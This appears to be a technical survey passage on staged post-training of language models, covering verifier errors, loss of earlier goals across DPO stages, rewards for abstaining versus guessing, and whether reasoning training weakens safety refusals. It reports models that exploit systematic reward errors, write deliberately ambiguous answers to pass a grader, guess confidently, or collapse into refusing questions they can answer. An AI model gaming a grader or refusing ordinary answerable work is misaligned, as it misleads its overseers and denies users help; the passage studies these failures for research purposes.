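In the safety experiment, the researchers trained the policy and the reward model on largely different categories of harm, so each had gaps. They compared the method with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, run with the uncorrected reward model. A stronger reward model scored the results. On its safety scale, where lower is better, plain PPO scored 3.92. Adding labels for randomly chosen responses brought the score to −1.46, and adding the same number of labels for high-conflict responses brought it to −3.53. On helpfulness, where higher is better, the scores in the same order were −2.32, 1.06 and 3.31.

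No people took part; GPT-4o supplied the labels behind these figures, and the grading model supplied them in parallel runs. Stricter selection thresholds gave better results with fewer labels, which the researchers credit to better targeting, but oddly, the randomly chosen sets also did better as they shrank. Comparisons between random and targeted labels at the same threshold are therefore more convincing than comparisons between thresholds.

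Anyone who uses the conflict score should also check response length. The log-probability of a whole response tends to fall as the response gets longer, so a good but long answer can look like a conflict.

### Separating random errors from systematic ones

Two evaluators may disagree because one of them is noisy. To check, the designer can have each evaluator score the same pair of responses several times. If the verdict keeps changing, the error is at least partly random. If a reward model always gives the same input the same score, the designer can instead reword the responses without changing their meaning and see whether the verdict changes. A stable error that clusters on one kind of prompt, or follows the length or formatting of responses, is systematic, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

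*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) shows why random and systematic verifier errors affect training differently. Suppose every training pair should push the model in the same direction, and a verifier independently reverses a fraction ρ of them. The average update is then the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 10% reversals, it keeps the right direction and 80% of its size. Systematic errors can also turn the update towards something other than the intended goal.

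If the honesty reward model is right whenever the two reward models disagree, the helpfulness reward model reverses 16.4% of all pairs in the invented table. Training then keeps 84% of its signal on ordinary questions but has a signal of −84% on unanswerable ones, so the model learns the opposite of what it should about unanswerable questions. The average signal is 67%, the same as it would be on both kinds of question if the errors were spread at random.

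Two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about how much verifier errors matter. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) argues in its subtitle that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical tasks, and the largest also on legal and financial tasks. A language model acting as verifier checked each response against a list of expert criteria, and the policy learned by GRPO without a KL penalty. The researchers compared 12 verifiers and had three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) grade the trained policies on held-out tasks. These models also provided the reference verdicts for measuring each verifier's accuracy.

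A verifier's agreement with these references did not reliably predict how well its policy performed. The researchers measured agreement by F1, which combines the share of a verifier's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical tasks.

| Training verifier | F1 | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
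| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Across all three fields, training with Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best verifier on average, and grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. However, the researchers picked it after seeing the results, and nobody trained a policy with a frontier model as verifier, so the results don't prove that Gemma works equally well.

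Their data also include many cases where training made the model worse. The Qwen3 8B verifier had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, but the policy trained with it scored half as much as the untrained model. Smaller models got worse more often. On the mixed set of hard and easier medical tasks, seven of the eleven verifiers with completed runs left the 1.7-billion-parameter model below its untrained score of 0.29, though two of them by only 0.01. The evidence supports only the claim that some cheap verifiers work very well and that overall agreement is a poor guide to which ones, which is narrower than the paper's subtitle. The subtitle's claim has stronger support when errors are random. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which randomly reversing up to 20% of test results on coding tasks lowered performance by only about one point.

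Lin trained models that answer questions about images. Each model wrote four answers to a question, a verifier scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for training. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, this raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on new ones. Lin then used the same method on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, with three Qwen models and two Gemini verifiers. Across the six combinations, accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by 1.42 on held-out questions. A designer who checked only the training questions would have concluded that the stage had worked.

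Much of that failure came from poor generalisation rather than verifier error. When Lin used the correct answers to order the pairs, the models gained 6.67 points on the training questions but only 0.80 on held-out ones. The verifiers' errors account for the remaining 2.2 points, approximately. The size of the average drop is uncertain because the held-out set had only 200 questions and Lin ran most combinations only once.

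The measured update directions still suggest that the verifier's errors aren't purely random. For one model and verifier, the update from correctly ordered pairs had a cosine of 0.31 with the direction that would improve held-out answers, while the update from the verifier's own pairs had a cosine of −0.13. Cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Randomly reversing pairs weakens an update but doesn't reverse its direction on average, so random errors don't easily explain the change of sign. Keeping only pairs in which the verifier was at least 90% confident in the preferred answer raised the cosine to 0.22. The same filter changed the average held-out result across the six combinations from a loss to a gain of 0.98 points.

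The two studies are compatible. Plesner and colleagues looked for a good verifier among many and found some that were both good and cheap, along with some that did harm. Lin reused verifiers that had worked on one benchmark and found that they could fail on another. The studies used different models, tasks and training algorithms. Both give reason not to approve a verifier because of a good average, whether in agreement with a reference or in past success. Neither study isolates the kinds of error that did the damage, so a designer still needs a short trial run and held-out questions from the target task.

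### Testing every earlier goal after each stage

The check after training also produces a table, with a row for the starting model and each later stage, and a column for every goal. All rows need to use the same held-out tests and the same fixed baseline. If each model is compared only with its immediate predecessor, performance on a goal can drop a little at every stage without any single drop looking serious.

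Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, built such tables for successive stages of DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. DPO starts from the formula for a stage's optimum, which the researchers behind it rearranged to express the reward gap between responses a and b through the policy itself:

r(a) − r(b) = β (log[π(a)/π(b)] − log[πref(a)/πref(b)])

DPO treats the right-hand side as the policy's own reward gap, or margin. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, training minimises −log σ(margin), where the logistic function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. This loss is large when the margin is negative and close to zero when the margin is large and positive. Training therefore makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference policy.

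Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four pairs of goals, each from a different dataset, in both orders. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference, but the tests measured all margins against the original model. A margin of zero therefore means no average change from the original model. The researchers also report accuracy, the share of test pairs whose margin is positive. An accuracy of 50% is neutral and does not mean the model prefers the right response half the time. The table gives margins, with accuracy in brackets.

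| Dataset and order | First goal after stage 1 | First goal after stage 2 | Second goal after stage 1 | Second goal after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.731 (66.1%) | 0.228 (55.4%) | −0.362 (41.1%) | 0.609 (59.7%) |
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.925 (67.0%) | 0.707 (61.4%) | −0.508 (38.1%) | 0.283 (57.8%) |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, then coherent | 4.048 (86.1%) | 3.776 (80.1%) | −0.005 (51.2%) | 1.023 (59.8%) |
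| HelpSteer2: coherent, then verbose | 0.925 (66.0%) | 0.720 (57.0%) | −0.363 (45.3%) | 3.780 (83.9%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.071 (95.6%) | 16.930 (95.9%) | 0.761 (51.4%) | 1.575 (58.7%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.622 (67.3%) | 1.230 (57.4%) | 1.318 (73.5%) | 13.184 (95.4%) |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.195 (85.1%) | 15.114 (87.8%) | 7.471 (84.3%) | 13.572 (86.0%) |
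| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.331 (82.4%) | 13.114 (84.1%) | 6.152 (85.8%) | 15.745 (87.9%) |

The largest loss is in the top row, where harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228, a fall of 69%. At the study's β of 0.3, helpfulness training had multiplied the odds of the preferred response by about 11 on average, but that factor fell to about 2 after harmlessness training. In the reverse order, helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin from 0.925 to 0.707, a fall of 24%. The first goal stayed above its baseline in both cases, so the later stage undid only part of the earlier training.

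The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset gave a very different result. Its harmlessness pairs often contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. Training on them produced a margin of 14.07, and later helpfulness training raised it to 16.93. The researchers credit the strength of the safety signal, but the table suggests another reason. The two goals were not opposed to begin with, since helpfulness training alone raised the harmlessness margin by 1.318. In HH-RLHF, it lowered the margin by 0.362. The PKU-SafeRLHF result therefore doesn't show that a strong safety signal survives a later stage that works against it.

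In the UltraFeedback experiment, training for either instruction-following or honesty improved both. That experiment used about three times as many updates per stage as the HH-RLHF experiment, so its larger margins don't necessarily mean better data.

The average margin can rise while accuracy falls. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others in the average, so a designer who tracked only the average margin would have recorded an improvement.

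The figures also allow a test of the rule that rewards from successive stages add up. If they do, the final margin on a goal should equal the sum of the effects that training on each goal alone has on that margin. For helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the sum is 0.731 − 0.508 = 0.223, and the measured margins were 0.228 and 0.283, depending on the order. The sum is within 13% of the measured value for twelve of the sixteen final margins in the table, and the largest error is 28%. This match doesn't confirm the theory, because small changes to a model's parameters tend to have roughly additive effects anyway. But it does suggest a low-compute way to forecast the final margins, by training each stage separately from the same starting model, testing every goal, and adding the effects.

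The biggest loss came from the harmlessness stage, which lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 in a model already trained for helpfulness and by 0.508 in a model without that training. The stage seems to have pushed the model away from helpful answers in general, with little sign that it specifically erased the earlier training.

### Which pairs change, and what the gradients show

Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a goal's average, so Bhandari and colleagues also followed individual test pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's average log-probability per token from the preferred response's, and compared the difference before and after stage 2. They then sorted the pairs into quarters by their result after stage 1.

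When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness in HH-RLHF, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved. The quarter of pairs with the weakest preferences did not change on average, while the quarter with the strongest fell by 0.093. In UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter also changed most, but it rose by 0.805 for instruction-following and 1.027 for honesty. The strongest preferences are therefore not always the least or the most likely to weaken in later training. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement, which could explain part of the fall in HH-RLHF but not the gains in UltraFeedback.

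The result also depends on the measure. After coherence training in HelpSteer2, the verbosity margin summed over whole responses fell from 4.048 to 3.776, but 60.9% of the individual pairs improved on the per-token average. Verbose responses are usually longer, so the total and the average can easily move in different directions.

To look for a cause, the researchers compared two gradients at intervals during stage 2: the gradient for the current goal and the gradient that the earlier goal would have produced on a fixed batch. If the later stage directly opposed the earlier one, the cosine between them should have been clearly negative. Across all eight runs, the average cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Several of these runs showed damage anyway, so perpendicular gradients don't establish that an earlier goal is safe.

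A perpendicular update can do harm because a gradient describes only the effect of a very small step. Once a model has trained on a goal, moving the parameters far enough in almost any direction can make it worse at that goal. The researchers also mention that the signals differ in strength and that stage 2 includes no data for the earlier goal. They regard the gradient evidence as suggestive, not causal.

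The near-zero average cosine may understate direct opposition. A gradient from a small batch is noisy, and unrelated noise in two gradients pulls their cosine towards zero. The average could also combine pairs that conflict and pairs that help each other. And the harmlessness stage lowered helpfulness by almost the same amount whatever the model had trained on before, which looks more like a consistent push against helpfulness than random drift.

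The researchers trained only small sets of added parameters, known as LoRA adapters, and left the original model frozen. Stage 2 moved the adapter in a direction almost perpendicular to its values after stage 1. This second measurement adds little, because most of the overall size of those values probably came from the random numbers with which such adapters normally start, not from training. The size was nearly the same in all eight runs, between 48.8 and 49.4, even though the number of updates ranged from 58 to 875.

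The results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' proof behind Reward Consistency, which describes what happens when two goals score the same pair of responses. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appear in both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data, and no pair has opposite labels, so filtering pairs by their labels would find no conflict. Only scoring each dataset with the other goal's reward model could reveal a conflict.

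Goals can also conflict inside a single evaluator. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found neurons in reward models that promote either helpfulness or harmlessness and often suppress the other. Reward models they trained on both goals frequently did worse than those trained on one. Merging two evaluators into a single reward model may therefore hide the conflict from the designer without resolving it. Gradients may also conflict when several rewards act together in one reinforcement-learning run, even if the gradients in successive DPO stages are perpendicular.

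Bhandari and colleagues' study has important limits. It covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and the adapters have about 1% as many. Each run used a single random seed, so the smaller differences between orders could be due to chance. All the evaluators were sets of preference pairs, so the study didn't test verifiers or teachers.

The tests also scored only fixed responses, not text that the trained models generated. A model can keep its preference for one fixed response over another and still answer users in a way that resembles neither. A table for a real pipeline therefore also needs measurements of generated text, such as how often the model abstains on unanswerable questions or refuses harmless requests. It also needs a column for behaviour that no stage deliberately trains. When OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, its release checks included no specific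 test for sycophancy.

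## Honesty about ignorance against rewards for correct answers

A verifier that rewards only correct answers gives guessing a higher expected reward than abstaining, so it can undo an earlier stage that trained the model to admit ignorance. This conflict is unusually easy to predict from the rewards alone, but fixing it has been harder.

### When guessing pays

Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer, −c for a wrong one and a for an abstention, and the model has a chance p of being right. A guess then earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Guessing pays when this exceeds a, which rearranges to

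p > (a + c)/(1 + c)

With c = 0 and a = 0, the threshold is zero, so the model should guess however slim its chances are. With c = 1 and a = 0, the threshold is 1/2, so it should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A designer who wants the model to be at least 80% sure before it answers can set c = 4 and a = 0. Rewarding abstention also raises the threshold. With c = 0 and a = 0.5, it is again 1/2.

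With a = 0, the threshold is c/(1 + c), a rule Chow published in 1970. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) credit the current interest in this rule to a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues argued that models hallucinate partly because tests reward confident guessing, and they recommended penalties for errors.

The rule describes a model that accurately estimates its chance of answering each question correctly and acts on that estimate. Reinforcement learning can only approach this behaviour through updates on sampled responses, and those updates can change the model in quite different ways.

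### Abstention in a group of eight rollouts

If one of eight rollouts on a question is correct, five are wrong and two abstain, a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest gives an average reward of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. GRPO then gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. The update therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a false answer.

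If six rollouts are wrong and two abstain, all eight rewards are zero and the group has no effect on training. A binary reward therefore discourages abstention whenever a guess in the group is correct, and never encourages it.

If the designer rewards abstentions more than errors, each abstention in the group with six wrong answers gets an advantage of +1.73 and each error gets −0.58. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these advantages are the same whether the gap between the two rewards is 0.01 or 1. Lowering the abstention reward therefore doesn't weaken the push towards abstaining in such groups, as long as it stays above the reward for an error.

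Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, sampled eight responses per question from a Llama and a Qwen model. Among the groups of eight that influence abstention, most contained only errors and abstentions. Early training can therefore teach a model to abstain before it has much chance to find correct answers. Once the model abstains on everything, it stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

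The same division also changes the confidence threshold when answers are rare. If a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues show that training then moves the model towards a threshold of 1/2. Setting c = 4.5 is meant to require 82% confidence, but in these groups training encourages answers the model is only 50% sure of. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, avoids both distortions, though it can't prevent every collapse.

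### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training open models on solvable problems makes them guess at unsolvable ones. They used PPO to train four models (Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

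Refusals fell after training for every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions. The instruction-tuned Qwen model refused to answer 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after it. Average refusal rates were already low before training, between 0% and 20%. The drop extended to factual questions, which the training didn't include. The researchers named this loss the hallucination tax.

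They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini created these, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague. The reward on these problems was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The table gives refusal rates after training.

| Model | Word problems, standard training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, standard training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
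|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The three larger models lost little accuracy on most mathematics tests. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, both Qwen models stayed level and Llama fell from 43% to 40%. They lost three to eight points on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model lost ten points on the competition problems and gained hardly any ability to refuse. Its average refusal rate reached about 90% only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

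At 50%, average accuracy fell more noticeably, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, although the instruction-tuned Qwen model stayed between 50% and 53%.

The 99% refusal rate on factual questions doesn't show whether the models had become honest about facts or just reluctant to state any. A model that declined every factual question would score 100%, and all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical. The training labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and found that about 13% were faulty.

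When a question is answerable but the model doesn't know the answer, the reward used by Shi and colleagues still gives an abstention the same zero as an error. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) goes further, giving −1 for "I don't know" on an answerable question but 0 for a wrong answer. On unanswerable questions, it gives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if the model correctly identifies what is missing, as judged by a small verifier model. This makes refusals more useful, but on answerable questions, even a hopeless guess scores higher than honestly admitting ignorance.

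The loss of abstention goes beyond these four models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with faults such as unknown answers and false premises. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than small ones. Che and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At least 33 of more than 36 public frontier models scored below zero, which means they gave more wrong answers than right ones. These figures describe released models and can't isolate the effect of a single training stage. The controlled training experiments all use models of at most 8 billion parameters.

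### What the model still knows

A model that stops abstaining may still be able to identify which questions it should decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but do not indicate this in their answers.

In a more direct test, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026, *Honesty Is a Race*) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "not derivable" only when the model supplied a certificate that a program accepted. When the reward for an unproved "derivable" was too high, the model ended up giving that answer for nearly every puzzle.

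Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the model's internal activations. When they applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed and gave it one puzzle of each kind, it still ranked the two correctly between 92% and 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning had changed the model's reports but left its internal distinction between the two kinds of puzzle largely intact. The result comes from one artificial task, but it would help explain why two of the models in the hallucination-tax study learned to refuse within about 50 training steps.

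### Fixed rewards for abstaining

The simplest remedy is to give abstention the same reward on every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values for this reward on multiple-choice medical questions, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The threshold column follows from the formula above.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 2B: abstains | Granite 2B: correct | Qwen3 4B: abstains | Qwen3 4B: correct |
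|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

The questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. In the first row, even a random guess does as well as abstaining, and neither model abstains. Granite's behaviour changes abruptly between the second and third rows, about where the threshold passes its average accuracy without the option to abstain (46.8%). Qwen's accuracy without that option is 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and its behaviour changes more gradually. With only about 100 test questions, small differences could be chance, but a jump from 7% to 78% is too large for that.

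A model's average accuracy would matter less if the model judged each question separately, because it would still answer the questions it knew well. Che and colleagues tested whether a penalty can stop a model from answering even those. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything lost points on average, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They measured its median probability of answering on 500 held-out questions that it could answer with 94% to 97% accuracy. In all three runs, this probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, it stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones.

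These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the collapse had another cause. The model shares parameters across questions, and a general shift towards refusing is the fastest way to stop losing points. The KL penalty counters this shift less strongly as the model answers less often. If the model answers with probability P, the gradients of both the reward and the penalty contain the factor P(1 − P), which approaches zero as P does. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve shows an improvement. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after more than 6,000.

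A designer can therefore compare the model's average accuracy on the stage's prompts with the threshold before training. If accuracy is lower, answering every prompt scores worse than abstaining on every prompt, and a collapse is possible. Granite at a threshold of 50% fits this pattern. So does an experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov on grade-school mathematics, where the model started with 70.1% accuracy. It ended up answering at most 3% of the problems when the penalty was about 9 (a threshold of 90%), but it kept answering when the penalty was about 2.9 (a threshold of 75%), even though its starting accuracy was below that threshold too. Bottman and Oblomkov argue that a model that starts slightly below its threshold can escape collapse if its answers improve quickly enough, though only one run tested the penalty of 2.9.

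Abstention rewards can also fail in the opposite way, leaving a model that never abstains. On open-ended mathematics, Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training, or in about one group of eight answers in 400. The reward therefore had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained. The researchers then introduced the behaviour through SFT, replacing a random 30% of the target answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%, compared with 46% right and 54% wrong at the start. Replacing the answers to questions the model had got wrong, instead of a random selection, worked less well, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers attribute this to the higher share of abstentions in that training data, about 60%.

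### Rewarding abstention only on questions the model can't answer

A fixed reward treats questions the model always answers correctly the same as questions it never does. Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, distinguishes them using the eight rollouts for each question. If any rollout is correct, the question counts as known, and both errors and abstentions get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and errors get −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain binary reward, so that the model learns to recall as much as it can. In the second stage, every question uses the new rule.

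The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL with a purely binary first stage | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

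The last row is the most relevant to the order of stages. After a purely binary first stage, the model never abstained, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward and the behaviour didn't return.

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL produces fewer errors and more correct answers than the untrained model. Compared with binary training, it lowers correct answers by 13.6 points and errors by 27 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors count. If each error cancels out c correct answers, binary training has the best total of the three trained policies in rows two to four when c is below about 0.5, KARL when c is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the fixed reward when c is higher. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KARL is best only when c is between about 0.28 and 0.75. KARL ranks first for both models on the paper's own reliability score, but at c = 1 the fixed reward does better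 on Qwen, even though the model then abstains on 83% of questions.

The fixed reward also lowered accuracy outside the training topic. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% with the fixed reward, but only to 62.5% with KARL.

KARL's weak point is that it counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly even once in eight rollouts. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of doing so, and one guessing on four-option questions has a 90% chance. In those cases, KARL assigns exactly the same advantages as a binary reward and discourages abstention. Using fewer rollouts causes the opposite error, where known questions count as unknown. With four rollouts instead of eight, correct answers fell to 32.2% and abstentions rose to 56.8%. On a training set where the model was already right about 90% of the time, it had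 so few unknown questions to practise on that it learned to abstain on only 0.5% of test questions.

*REIN* (2026) also rewards abstention only when a group of rollouts suggests that the question is beyond the model, and separately trains the model to judge its own reasoning. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns agents that search for information, bases the reward for declining to answer on the estimated chance of failure and reduces that reward when the policy starts to collapse into refusal.

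A designer also has to decide what counts as an abstention. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, the policy learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. They now detect abstentions by matching fixed phrases and use the language model only to grade the other responses.

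### Rewarding everything that isn't false

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method called binary retrieval-augmented reward. A verifier model compares the whole response with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. An abstention therefore earns as much as a correct answer. In the formula, a = 1 and c = 0, so the threshold is 1 and guessing never has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

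After training on real user requests, Qwen3-8B was tested on short factual questions, with permission to say "I don't know". On PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure, it abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

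When the prompt required an answer, the model's accuracy on PopQA was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost the facts. It was still far from cautious, since about 60% of the PopQA answers it gave when it could decline to answer were wrong.

With a threshold of 1, the model surprisingly still answers some questions. The researchers credit the KL penalty, which favors keeping correct answers and replacing only doubtful ones. But with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, the formula for a stage's optimum predicts that the model would abstain on practically everything it wasn't certain of. GRPO's rescaling makes the formula only approximate here, but the prediction is so extreme that early stopping probably explains much of why the model still answers. The researchers stopped training when the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%.

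The method can also reward saying less. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly removed false ones. In a comparison of KL settings, a low β led to very short, uninformative responses, and tripling β prevented this. The method also depends on the starting model. Qwen3 could already express uncertainty, so the reward had an existing behavior to reinforce.

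### Applying the threshold after training

All these methods build a decision about risk into the model, but a medical service and a quiz game may need different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that one earlier method trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper instead proposes training a model to follow explicit confidence targets.

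Che and colleagues remove abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence s between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − s)²

The squared term, called the Brier score, is best on average when the confidence s equals the model's true chance of being right. The system then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold the operator chooses.

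The first term is necessary because rewarding only accurate confidence can encourage a model to give more wrong answers. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, its average reward is αp + 1 − p(1 − p). Without the first term, the average is lowest at p = 1/2, so a model that is right 30% of the time could raise its reward by being wrong more often and reporting lower confidence. With α above 1, greater accuracy always increases the reward.

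With α = 2 on the same mixture of easy and hard questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 78% to 81% of questions after the threshold was applied, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. The researchers took the confidence from a linear probe on the model's internal state, not from anything it wrote. They didn't test whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words, and they limited their claims to answers that a program can grade.

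## Safety training before and after other reinforcement learning

Rewards for correct answers directly discourage abstention, but they affect refusals of dangerous requests less directly. A mathematics or coding stage normally contains no dangerous requests, so its reward doesn't penalise refusing them. It can weaken those refusals only by changing parameters that all prompts share. The size of this effect matters to developers who teach a model to refuse before they train it to reason. If safety training comes last instead, it can reduce the model's reasoning ability and may not correct a fault that earlier reinforcement learning taught.

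### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, use the formula for a stage's optimum to work out when RLVR leaves safety unchanged. They fix a prompt and give each path that a response can take a chance g of earning the reward and a chance s of being safe. Training multiplies the probability of each path by w = exp(g/β) and rescales, so the share of safe responses changes by

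Cov(s, w) / E(w)

Cov(s, w) is the covariance of s and w, and E(w) is the average of w, both over the reference policy's responses. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the share of safe responses stays the same.

Mathematics training meets this condition for a dangerous request because its reward never applies to the request, so w is the same for every response. But this is again the lookup-table prediction, which ignores shared parameters. The condition fails when the reward favors compliance on a training prompt. Suppose a coding stage accidentally includes a request for harmful software, along with tests for it. If a compliant reply always passes and a refusal never does, then with a β of 0.1, the odds of refusing fall by a factor of about 22,000.

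Cho and colleagues also prove that when independence fails, the change is at most the square root of the χ² divergence between the new policy and the reference, another measure of how far apart two policies are. In practice this limit is often too loose to help. With a small β, the optimum puts almost all its probability on correct responses. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the limit is then √(1/0.2 − 1) = 2, but a share can't change by more than 1. The limit falls below 1 only for problems that the reference policy already solves more than half the time. This objection applies to the researchers' own runs, which used a β of at most 0.001.

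Their experiments, which are more informative, used 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets to test Qwen2.5 models before and after training. Six of the trained models had gone through RLVR and two through SFT on long reasoning traces. The researchers ran the RLVR training for three of the six themselves. One judge model scored the harm in each reply from 0 to 4, and another classified the reply as harmful or not. On average, the harm score fell by 0.019 after RLVR and rose by 0.828 after SFT. The share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 after SFT.

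These averages combine very different starting points. The table pools the five datasets to give each model's overall share of harmful replies.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
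| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
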